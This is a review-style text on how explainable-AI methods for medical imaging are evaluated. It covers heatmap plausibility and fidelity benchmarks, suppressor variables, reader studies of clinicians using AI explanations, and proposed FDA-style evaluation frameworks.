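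Asking doctors to rate heatmaps gives the least consistent answers. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) had six neurosurgeons score how closely heatmaps matched their clinical judgement. Agreement among the neurosurgeons was 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### The early benchmarks

Saporta and colleagues tested seven methods on radiographs from Stanford Hospital, using networks that detect ten findings. Grad-CAM did best overall, but its average IoU was 26.6% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% below. The gaps were widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

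The network could detect a finding accurately even when the heatmap located it poorly. It detected tubes, pacemakers and other support devices with an AUC of 0.969, yet Grad-CAM's hit rate for them was 0.357. Heatmaps did worse on small, long or irregular shapes, and Saporta and colleagues suspect that this is partly because Grad-CAM's grid is coarse. A low score may therefore reflect the heatmap's resolution and be weak evidence of what the network used.

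*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight saliency methods on two public image collections, one for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia. The study treated every pixel as a separate prediction and scored how well the heatmap picked out the diseased pixels, with 1 as a perfect score.

| What marks the disease | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
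|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst attribution method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the outlines from earlier patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average outline is the same for every patient and uses no classifier, but it beat seven of the eight attribution methods on pneumonia. Any claim that a heatmap is plausible should include this comparison. Judging by the bottom row, a hospital that mainly wants to know where the disease is should probably buy software trained to locate it.

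XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over regions of the image, was also the most stable method when Arun and colleagues retrained the network. But it failed the weight-randomisation test on both collections because its heatmaps changed too little. Grad-CAM passed. A buyer who looked only at plausibility and stability would have picked XRAI. The failure may be partly an artefact, since the regions come from the image and their outlines don't depend on the weights.

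Jin and colleagues studied a harder case, in which a network grades brain tumours from four types of MRI scan. One neurosurgeon told them that 90% of the time spent reading such an MRI goes on a single type, the scan taken after an injection of contrast dye. A good heatmap should therefore mark the right place on the right scan. Their score, modality-specific feature importance, is a weighted average:

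$$\mathrm{MSFI}=\frac{\sum_m \varphi_m\,p_m}{\sum_m \varphi_m}$$

Here $p_m$ is the share of the attribution on scan type $m$ that lies inside the tumour, and $\varphi_m$ is how much that scan type contributes to the network's accuracy. If two scan types have $\varphi_m$ values of 0.8 and 0.2 and $p_m$ values of 0.25 and 0.75, the score is 0.35, although the plain average of the $p_m$ values is 0.50.

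Sixteen methods scored between 0.04 and 0.54 on real patients. Grad-CAM, the best method on Saporta and colleagues' radiographs, came last, so a manufacturer cannot assume that a method will work equally well on another type of image. For 12 of the 16 methods, scores differed significantly between correct and wrong predictions, but they overlapped so much that a doctor could hardly have used the heatmap to spot an error.

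### Newer models and new hospitals

In a larger test of the same question, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026) trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on NIH radiographs. They tested both on radiographs from other NIH patients, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings at Stanford, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Across all the annotated findings in Hanoi, the models' hit rates were 32.7% and 22.4%, respectively.

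Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were wrong, depending on the network and the site. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could identify these errors by measuring how strongly the attribution was concentrated in the chest, compared with an even spread over the image. The table gives the AUC for telling correct findings from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Confidence means how far the network's output was above its threshold.

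| Test site | Grad-CAM, DenseNet-121 | Confidence, DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 |

Combining the heatmap score with confidence hardly improved error detection anywhere, and in Hanoi it made detection worse for DenseNet-121. At the NIH, findings with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, but in Hanoi they were more likely to be right. The rule learned at the NIH therefore adjusted for heatmap concentration in the wrong direction in Hanoi. Much of this reversal probably came from differences in which findings the network produced at each site.

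The score is crude because a heatmap over the wrong lung counts as much as one over the pneumonia. A score based on the lesion itself might better separate right from wrong, but a hospital could not use it on new patients because nobody has outlined their lesions yet.

Researchers have begun to test models that handle both images and text. *XBench* (2025) tests seven such models on chest radiographs, and *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) compares multimodal language models with the radiologists and heatmaps from Saporta and colleagues' benchmark. A language model that correctly points to a collapsed lung can find one, but the location it gives is a separate output from its diagnosis, which it may have based on something else.

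### Why rewarding plausibility can select the wrong explanation

When a network relies on a hospital label, a faithful heatmap should highlight the label, even though this makes the heatmap implausible. Suppose such a network correctly detects pneumonia in 100 patients, relying on the hospital label in 60 and on the shadow in the lung in the other 40. A faithful method marks the label 60 times and the shadow 40 times, so its hit rate is 0.40. A second method ignores the network and marks the densest patch in the lungs, and its hit rate is 0.85. A developer who chooses by hit rate will pick the second method and lose the only sign that the network relies on the label. If the developer instead covered the labels and retrained the network to rely on the shadows, the faithful method's hit rate would rise towards 1, while the second method's would stay at 0.85.

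Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that poor overlap can mean that the network relies on the wrong evidence, that the attribution method misrepresents a sound network, or both. Good overlap is also ambiguous, as Arun and colleagues' average outline shows.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes an extreme case in which developers train a separate program on human-written explanations. The program learns to produce convincing reasons, but nothing ensures that they match how the model made its decision. It could write the same paragraph about a cloudy lung whether the model had used the lung or a label on the image.

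The risk is greatest when the output is wrong, but plausibility tests are usually least informative in those cases. A healthy lung has no lesion to outline, so the tests tend to exclude false alarms, and Saporta and colleagues' main comparison included only correctly detected findings. Yet Jin and colleagues observed that doctors tended to assume a heatmap faithfully showed the network's reasoning, and to accept or reject the network's suggestion on that basis.

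*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, keeps plausibility as a goal because people more easily accept and interpret explanations that match their expectations. But acceptance is a dubious aim when the diagnosis may be wrong. A better reason to assess plausibility is that once a method has passed fidelity tests, an implausible heatmap is a useful warning about the model. Jin and colleagues therefore want fidelity tested first.

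### Features that help without predicting the disease

Even a faithful attribution can look wrong to a doctor when the model is right. One cause is suppressor variables, which are features that have no statistical link to the disease but help the model by removing noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a model needs the patient's age to determine whether a reading is high.

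Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, reduce the problem to two features:

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta$$

Here $z$ is 1 for patients with the disease and −1 for those without it, and $\eta$ is a disturbance unrelated to the disease. In the medical example, $x_1$ would be blood pressure and $x_2$ the effect of age on it, each measured as a difference from its average. The model $x_1-x_2$, with weights 1 and −1, recovers $z$ exactly.

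| Patient | Blood pressure $x_1$ | Age effect $x_2$ | Model output | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 and −2 |
| Does not have it | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 and −2 |

Both patients get −2 for age, which is the weight of −1 times their age's distance of 2 from the average. A doctor would read this as evidence against the disease, although the disease is equally common at every age. Someone who knew that age made no difference might reject a model that makes no mistakes.

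When the two disturbances match only imperfectly, the best linear model still gives the suppressor some weight. Its weight divided by the informative feature's weight is $-c\,s_1/s_2$, where $c$ is the correlation between the disturbances and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations. Haufe and colleagues report that gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP can all give suppressors nonzero scores. Interpretable models can too, and a doctor reading the weight on age in such a model would make the same mistake without any attribution method.

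### Is a high score for a suppressor an error?

Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should, at minimum, give a feature a nonzero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. They call this the statistical association property. Age has no such association, so by this standard its score of −2 is misleading.

Age does affect the model's output. Replacing the age effect with its average of zero changes the output for the healthy patient from −1 to 1, a false alarm, so a deletion test would count age as important. The score is also useful because a clerk who enters the wrong age could cause a wrong diagnosis.

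Haufe and colleagues respond that it is unclear what "using a feature" means here. If the age effect really increased from 2 to 3, the first patient's blood pressure would rise from 3 to 4 and the output would still be 1. The output therefore changes with a typing error in the age field but not with age itself. Both sides are right about the arithmetic. An attribution can correctly describe how the model combines its inputs and still be wrong about what indicates the disease, so a chart of SHAP scores should not be titled "signs of disease in this patient".

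One alternative, the pattern method, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. It gives 1 for blood pressure and 0 for age, as Haufe's condition requires. But a doctor who saw only those scores would not know that an error in the recorded age could change the model's output.

This is why Haufe and colleagues want researchers to define the question before they design the method. A developer may want to know which inputs the model could do without, while a doctor may want to know whether the model relies on a feature with no biological relevance. Researchers would turn each question into a formal requirement, prove what they can about a method, and then test it on data where they know the right answer. The proposal leaves most of those requirements unwritten. It is also unclear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth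 data with suppressor variables* (2021) says the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

### Synthetic data with a known answer

Overlap with an outline tests fidelity when the model is known to use what the outline marks. Jin and colleagues created such a case with artificial brain tumours, round for low grade and irregular for high grade. In the training data, the tumour's shape always matched the correct grade on the contrast scan, but only 70% of the time on another type of scan. On test images where the two scans showed different shapes, the network was 99% accurate when the contrast scan matched the correct grade and 0% accurate when the other scan did, so it was relying on the contrast scan.

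A faithful heatmap should therefore concentrate on the tumour in that scan. The best method, Guided Backpropagation, averaged 0.49, and 14 of the 16 methods scored 0.23 or less. Even a faithful heatmap may score below 1, because a network that judges shape also needs the pixels just outside the tumour's edge. Still, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.03 even though the neurosurgeons had given it the highest average rating. They had rated heatmaps from a different network and for only two real patients, so this result is a reason to be cautious about relying on ratings, but it doesn't measure how far they mislead.

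Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used photographs of cats and dogs to test whether heatmaps can expose a shortcut. They added a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, to half of each in another, and to none in a third. Networks trained on the first set used the watermark, because their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

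All five attribution methods in the study highlighted the watermark, regardless of which set the network was trained on. Whether a test image contained a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the methods scored that area, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter.

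Some of those scores may have been faithful. Networks trained without watermarks did somewhat worse on watermarked images, so the watermarks must have affected their outputs. The evidence is weaker for networks trained with watermarks on half the images of each animal, because their AUC was almost the same with and without watermarks. The study did not include Grad-CAM or medical images, but metal markers and surgical clips are just as conspicuous on a radiograph. When a heatmap highlights one, the developer still needs a test like DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap to check whether it affects the diagnosis.

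## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Explanations usually make clinicians trust an AI system more, but they only sometimes improve diagnostic accuracy, and then by a few percentage points. They have not reliably helped clinicians reject wrong outputs. Nobody knows whether explanations improve patients' health, because the experiments end when the clinician makes a diagnosis.

### What a sound test measures

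In a sound reader study, clinicians judge the same cases without AI, with the AI's output alone, and with the output plus an explanation. The difference between the last two results is the effect of the explanation. A manufacturer that compares only clinicians without AI to clinicians with both the output and the explanation will mistake the benefit of the AI for a benefit of the explanation. Clinicians may also do better because they have seen a case before, so researchers should vary the order of the conditions or randomly assign different clinicians to each one.

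Studies must include cases where the AI is wrong, because that is when an explanation could do the most good or harm. Clinicians may rely too much on the machine, a danger called automation bias that the FDA cites in its guidance on decision support. They may also reject good advice, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) stresses that both mistakes can harm patients. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers need to report separately how often clinicians do each, because average accuracy can rise while automation bias gets worse.

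Suppose the question is whether a patient has pneumonia, and an explanation simply makes doctors more willing to agree with the AI.

| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | Accuracy if the AI is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 85% | 50% | 81.5% | 71% |
| AI with explanation | 90% | 60% | 85% | 70% |

The explanation seems to help with the better AI, although doctors accept more of the AI's mistakes. With these figures, the explanation raises accuracy whenever the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. If a study shows doctors only correct advice, any persuasive explanation will appear to help, whatever its content. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations but also states that the advice was correct in every case.

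### Heatmaps and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a systematically biased model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Such a bias can arise, for example, if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, because a model trained on their records may learn that being female lowers the risk (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

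The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest radiographs, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Participants first judged two patients without AI, with 73.0% accuracy. They then judged six more with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly chose which participants also saw explanations. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

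| | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model worsened clinicians' decisions far more than the standard model improved them. Explanations reduced the harm by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This is not good evidence that heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model, but the interval includes the possibility that they undo more than half of the harm. The standard model's predictions and explanations together produced a 4.4-point improvement. The explanations added 1.5 of those points, which could easily be chance.

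### Boxes and typical examples

The form of an explanation can affect how readily doctors accept advice. In 2022, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest radiographs with simulated AI advice that was right for six and wrong for two. Some saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice, while others saw a typical image of the suggested disease beside the patient's radiograph.

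When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical images. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The boxes also led physicians to agree with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. Yet physicians did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so asking them how useful it was would not have revealed the effect. Every physician saw an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

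### How much do explanations add to the AI's output?

Four other experiments compared an AI's output with and without an explanation. In the first, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians tried to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. The AI looks for features that dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. The explanation names and outlines these features.

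*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested an improved version on 76 dermatologists and tracked their eye movements. In a third experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) ranks this experiment among the most reliable of the 51 studies it reviews. In the fourth experiment, from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest radiographs.

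| Readers | Accuracy without AI | With AI alone | With AI and explanation | Gain from explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, melanoma (2024) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 0.9 points, not significant |
| Dermatologists, melanoma (2025) | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% | 2.8 points |
| Neurosurgeons, brain MRI | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | 0.8 points, not significant |
| Radiologists, lung lesions | Not tested | 79.1% | 83.8% | 4.7 points |

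In the two experiments with all three conditions, the AI's output improved accuracy by five or six points and the explanation added less than one. Explanations also affect clinicians differently, which averages don't show. In the 2024 melanoma study, they improved the accuracy of 52 participants and reduced that of 34.

That study also illustrates the risk of automation bias. With explanations, clinicians agreed with the system in 79.5% of cases, up from 77.1%. When the system was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. The second increase was not statistically significant, but explanations are supposed to expose errors, so agreement in these cases should have fallen.

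The 2.8-point gain in the later melanoma study is uncertain. The dermatologists saw the AI's output first and then returned to the same images with explanations, so seeing the images twice may account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because doctors tend to remember medical images poorly, although the evidence for that comes from radiology. Each dermatologist read 16 images, so the average gain is less than half an extra correct diagnosis per person. The dermatologists also agreed with the system slightly more often with explanations. Because the system was usually right, greater agreement could have raised their accuracy even if they never used the explanations to check its output.

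The lung lesion experiment provides better evidence of a benefit because it compared separate groups of radiologists. Both groups found 90.4% of the disease, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that the share of healthy radiographs they cleared rose from about 68% to 77%. Fewer false alarms could spare patients unnecessary scans, but they are not evidence that explanations help radiologists find more disease.

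### Written reasoning from a language model

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 published cases. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

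Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. The confidence interval for the second comparison runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true benefit could be tiny. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it did not (75%). The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. It was not statistically significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, though this also removed cases in which the AI could have made the most difference.

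Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw reasoning and 30.6% if they saw only the diagnosis. Those who saw the list followed its top diagnosis 80.0% of the time. Compared with the diagnosis alone, reasoning did not make radiologists better at rejecting bad advice, and the list seems to have made them much worse. These rates are imprecise because the reasoning group had only four wrong diagnoses.

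GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes on these cases. A test would then need many more cases to include enough errors to measure how radiologists respond to them.

### Trust, accuracy and patient outcomes

Trust is the outcome that explanations improve most easily. In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations increased clinicians' trust in the system by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, while their accuracy hardly changed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports higher trust in 24 of 33 assessments. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (2024) is less conclusive. Of its seven imaging studies, four found higher trust, two found little or no effect and one was unclear.

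More trust in an AI system is an improvement only if the trust is warranted. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found that 11 of 57 studies reported trust that matched the AI's competence. One of these varied whether the AI's advice was correct and found that clinicians made better decisions overall when they saw explanations.

Clinicians' satisfaction with an explanation is also a poor measure of whether it makes them more accurate. Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists found all three kinds of AI support about equally helpful, although accuracy differed among the three. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), clinicians used heatmaps of faces to help diagnose genetic syndromes. They found the support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses.

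A fair amount of evidence addresses accuracy, but much of it is weak. The imaging review found better decisions in 23 of 34 assessments, but rated only 8 of its 51 studies at low risk of bias. Of those eight, one tested people without medical expertise and another was a survey that did not measure decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in accurate systems and lowered it in error-prone ones, but sometimes led clinicians to accept more wrong advice. The review's preprint, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, notes that only five studies measured clinicians' performance, their decisions to follow or reject the advice, and their attitudes together. Researchers need all three to work out why an explanation helped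 or failed.

None of the experiments described here measured patient outcomes. To test whether explanations affect outcomes, researchers would have to give some clinicians the AI's output alone and others the same output with an explanation, then follow their patients. If 10% of patients had a bad outcome without explanations and 9% with them, the trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

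### How many papers test explanations on people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI provide evidence from a human study. They found 18,254 papers in Scopus, a large research database, and searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback", which left 253 papers. After reading these, they excluded 16 as off topic and found human evaluations in 128 of the rest, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

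The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search did not look for "user study", "reader study" or "clinician". The abstract of the 2024 melanoma paper contains none of the phrases used to find the 253, so this study of 116 clinicians would count as a paper without human testing. The 18,254 papers also include some that use explanations for scientific discovery and may not need a user study.

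Suh and colleagues respond that even a tenfold error would leave the share at only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey by Meike Nauta and colleagues, which found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences tested explanations on users. Human testing is therefore uncommon, but "fewer than 1%" is too low as an estimate for the whole field.

Many of the tests that do exist are poor. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Some tested explanations on only two or three experts, and many recruited students instead of the intended users. Researchers often just asked participants whether something was explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was obviously bad.

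### Why don't explanations help more?

Explanations may fail to improve decisions because they misrepresent the model, because clinicians lack the training or time to use them, or because they don't cover what clinicians need to know. These causes can occur together, and few experiments separate their effects.

The neurosurgeons' results may be partly due to an unfaithful explanation method. They saw heatmaps made with SmoothGrad, which scored only 0.03 in Jin and colleagues' test on artificial brain tumours, though with a different network. But more faithful explanations may help little if clinicians pay more attention to the diagnosis than to the reasoning. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study seem to have done so. They followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the reasoning was right and 94.0% of the time when it was wrong.

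Researchers can test whether the content of an explanation helps clinicians by giving them false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes such a test for software that recommends insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanation's scores among the patient's features without telling the clinicians. If clinicians do as well with shuffled scores as with real ones, the content of the explanation is not what helps them. Any reader study would benefit from this check.

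The evidence on training is mixed. Sarah Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it communicates. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained slightly more from explanations, but the 2025 study found no link with years of experience. Neither result shows what would happen if clinicians learned how attribution methods work and fail, because experience in dermatology is not training in explanations.

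Too much information may also be a problem. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the later version worked better partly because it showed only the system's highest-confidence explanation, whereas the earlier one showed them all. The dermatologists also had fewer other tasks, and the newer system was more accurate, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a simpler display. Most reader studies probably underestimate the problem of time pressure, because participants do not have patients waiting.

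The most convincing reason that explanations may not improve decisions is that many do not show whether a clinician should accept a particular output. Ghassemi and colleagues objected that a heatmap shows where a network found evidence but not what the evidence was. If a model underestimates heart failure in women, its heatmap may still be centred on the heart and look normal. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) found a similar gap in software that determines how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let radiologists check individual lesions, but not how the software used them to determine the cancer's stage.

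Clinicians may also ignore how certain the model says it is, even though this seems more directly relevant to their question than an explanation. In the 2024 melanoma study, their average trust score was 6.95 when the system reported high confidence in its diagnosis and 6.96 when it reported low confidence.

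## Which evaluation frameworks have been proposed for medical use?

The most detailed framework for medical images comes from four FDA scientists. They propose testing an explanation's stability, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order, and reporting the results on a standard card. Other researchers have proposed clinical guidelines, a score for compliance with the AI Act, a way to use explanations in British safety files, and general testing software. The proposals differ on which test should come first, and none sets a pass mark.

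### The FDA scientists' four tests

Lago and colleagues divide the evaluation into two stages. In the first, the manufacturer tests stability, plausibility and fidelity on images it already has. In the second, clinicians perform a task with and without the explanation. Only methods that pass all three tests go on to the second stage, which saves clinicians' time and keeps misleading explanations away from them.

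A useful explanation must be understandable and relevant to the task. When software estimates breast density, for example, a relevant heatmap highlights the dense tissue. *Clinical XAI*, a tutorial on explanations for risk prediction, goes beyond these criteria with a top tier of evaluation that covers whether clinicians use the explanations and what happens to patients.

Lago and colleagues want an "explainability card" to accompany each explanation method. The right-hand column below shows invented entries for a pneumonia detector.

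| Part of the card | What it covers | What a hospital might read |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | The method's name, type, reference and software version | "Grad-CAM, computed after training, version 2.1" |
| Context of use | The audience, task and model | "For radiologists reading adult chest radiographs" |
| Limitations and recommendations | Assumptions, known failures and advice | "Often misplaces shadows under 3 cm; do not use to measure size" |
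| Validation setting | The design of the validation, including any user studies | "1,200 radiographs from three hospitals; 20 radiologists" |
| Quantitative results | Scores for the four criteria | "Brightest point inside the outline in 58% of cases; radiologists, 89%" |

The entry on limitations could be the most valuable to a hospital, because few public summaries of AI devices disclose even basic facts about the model. The scores will be harder to use because Lago and colleagues let each manufacturer choose its own measures, so cards for competing products may have none in common.

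### The mammogram case study

To show how the tests work, Lago and colleagues used 150 computer-generated mammograms, half with a single lesion. They knew exactly where each lesion was and could produce the same breast at several radiation doses, which would be unethical with real patients. They trained a detector on fatty breasts with lesions of 7 mm radius, where it reached a perfect AUC of 1. They then tested it on 5 mm lesions so that it would make some mistakes.

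One study compared heatmaps from Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM. Eigen CAM is a fairly weak baseline because it does not use the network's output, so it is unlikely to explain that output well.

To test stability, Lago and colleagues lowered the dose and rotated the images, then measured how much the heatmaps changed. The heatmaps varied noticeably while the detector's accuracy stayed about the same, which they take as a sign of inconsistent explanations. But one of their examples is a rotation of 50 degrees, far more than a patient would normally move. Steady accuracy also doesn't prove that the detector kept using the same evidence, so some of the heatmap changes may have been correct.

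Ablation CAM matched the lesions significantly better than Eigen CAM. It also did better when the researchers masked the highlighted regions to test fidelity. They do not describe masking random regions of the same size, so it is unclear how much accuracy would have fallen with any mask of that size.

Lago and colleagues also randomised layers of the network. Accuracy fell under both methods because randomising layers makes the network perform badly, whichever method produces the heatmap. They recognise that someone who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that both methods had high fidelity.

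No clinicians took part, so the case study covers three of the four criteria. It also does not establish whether Ablation CAM is good enough to show to a radiologist. Lago and colleagues set no acceptance thresholds and say that developers must define and justify them for each application.

The journal *Bioengineering* published a revised version in January 2026 with the same case study. Lago and colleagues narrowed the title to medical imaging, compared their framework with two others and added a section on limitations. There they concede that accuracy can fall for several reasons after an image is altered, and that they are assuming the fall reflects a change in the network's reasoning. They also add that the card should explain what each criterion means and how much weight it has, to prevent incorrect claims.

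### Should plausibility come before fidelity?

Lago and colleagues test plausibility before fidelity because an explanation that doesn't match expert annotations may offer no meaningful insight, however closely it reflects the model. Yet they also describe a flawed classifier that distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap highlighting this information would have low plausibility but high fidelity. They conclude that testers should evaluate the two properties independently, which is hard to reconcile with making plausibility a condition for testing fidelity.

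If a method must pass every test, the order of the tests affects what the manufacturer learns from a failure, but not which methods pass.

| Heatmap matches the lesion | Heatmap reflects the network | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Test it with clinicians |
| Yes | No | Reject the attribution method |
| No | Yes | Investigate the network |
| No | No | Reject the attribution method |

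A tester who stops after a failed plausibility test cannot tell whether the network or the attribution method caused the failure, and may discard a faithful method, as in the earlier hospital label example.

This problem was unlikely to appear in the case study. The researchers could generate the same breast with and without a lesion, so the detector probably had few shortcuts to learn, and an implausible heatmap was most likely an error in the explanation method. The same inference would be unsafe for hospital radiographs, which contain markers, labels and chest drains that a detector could use as shortcuts.

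Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) use the opposite order in their earlier guidelines, *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*. They require fidelity, which they call "truthfulness", to be met before plausibility is considered, because a doctor who believes a false explanation may reject good advice or accept bad advice.

Jin and colleagues based the guidelines partly on a study in which 30 neurosurgeons saw heatmaps from software that grades brain tumours. One surgeon said they would not trust the software if it relied on areas outside the tumour, but would be "very reassured that the system is telling me that". A strict plausibility check would remove such heatmaps before any surgeon saw them, even though this surgeon would find them useful.

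The 2026 version of the FDA scientists' framework is slightly less strict because its discussion omits the 2025 statement that explanations with low stability, plausibility and fidelity need not go on to clinicians. But elsewhere the article still requires a method to pass all three tests first, and its conclusion now describes the criteria as a hierarchy, so the order of the tests is unchanged. This would be easy to fix by running the fidelity test whatever the plausibility result, since neither test needs new patients or clinicians' time beyond the annotations.

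### What happened when researchers applied clinical guidelines to 16 methods

Jin and colleagues propose five guidelines for explanations. An explanation should be understandable to clinicians without technical training, relevant to how they reason, and truthful about the model. It should look more reasonable when the model is right than when it is wrong, which they call informative plausibility. It should also appear quickly enough for the task.

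The first two guidelines concern the form of an explanation, so a developer can settle them once by talking to clinicians. The neurosurgeons understood heatmaps easily, but the highlighted areas puzzled them even when those areas matched their own knowledge. This was because a heatmap shows where something is without showing what it is. Jin and colleagues concluded that heatmaps were only partly relevant.

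Lago and colleagues object that most of these measures involve people and so add to the burden on manufacturers and regulators. This objection is overstated, because a computer can measure truthfulness and speed, and informative plausibility requires expert outlines, as Lago and colleagues' own plausibility test does.

The researchers applied the guidelines to 16 attribution methods on two tasks: grading brain tumours and detecting tears in the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. They trained each network five times with different random seeds. To measure truthfulness, they ran a deletion test on each heatmap and on a randomly shuffled copy of it, then subtracted the heatmap's area under the curve from the copy's. A score of zero means the heatmap was no better than its shuffled copy.

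| Method | Brain tumours | Knee |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.53 | −0.04 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Plain gradients | 0.09 | −0.05 |

No method beat random removal on the knee scans by any useful margin. The methods' rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.24 (not statistically significant), so success on brain scans was a poor guide to success on knee scans. However, the tasks differed in more than the organ. The researchers replaced removed areas with zeros in the brain scans and with an average value in the knee scans, and the two networks combined their scans in different ways.

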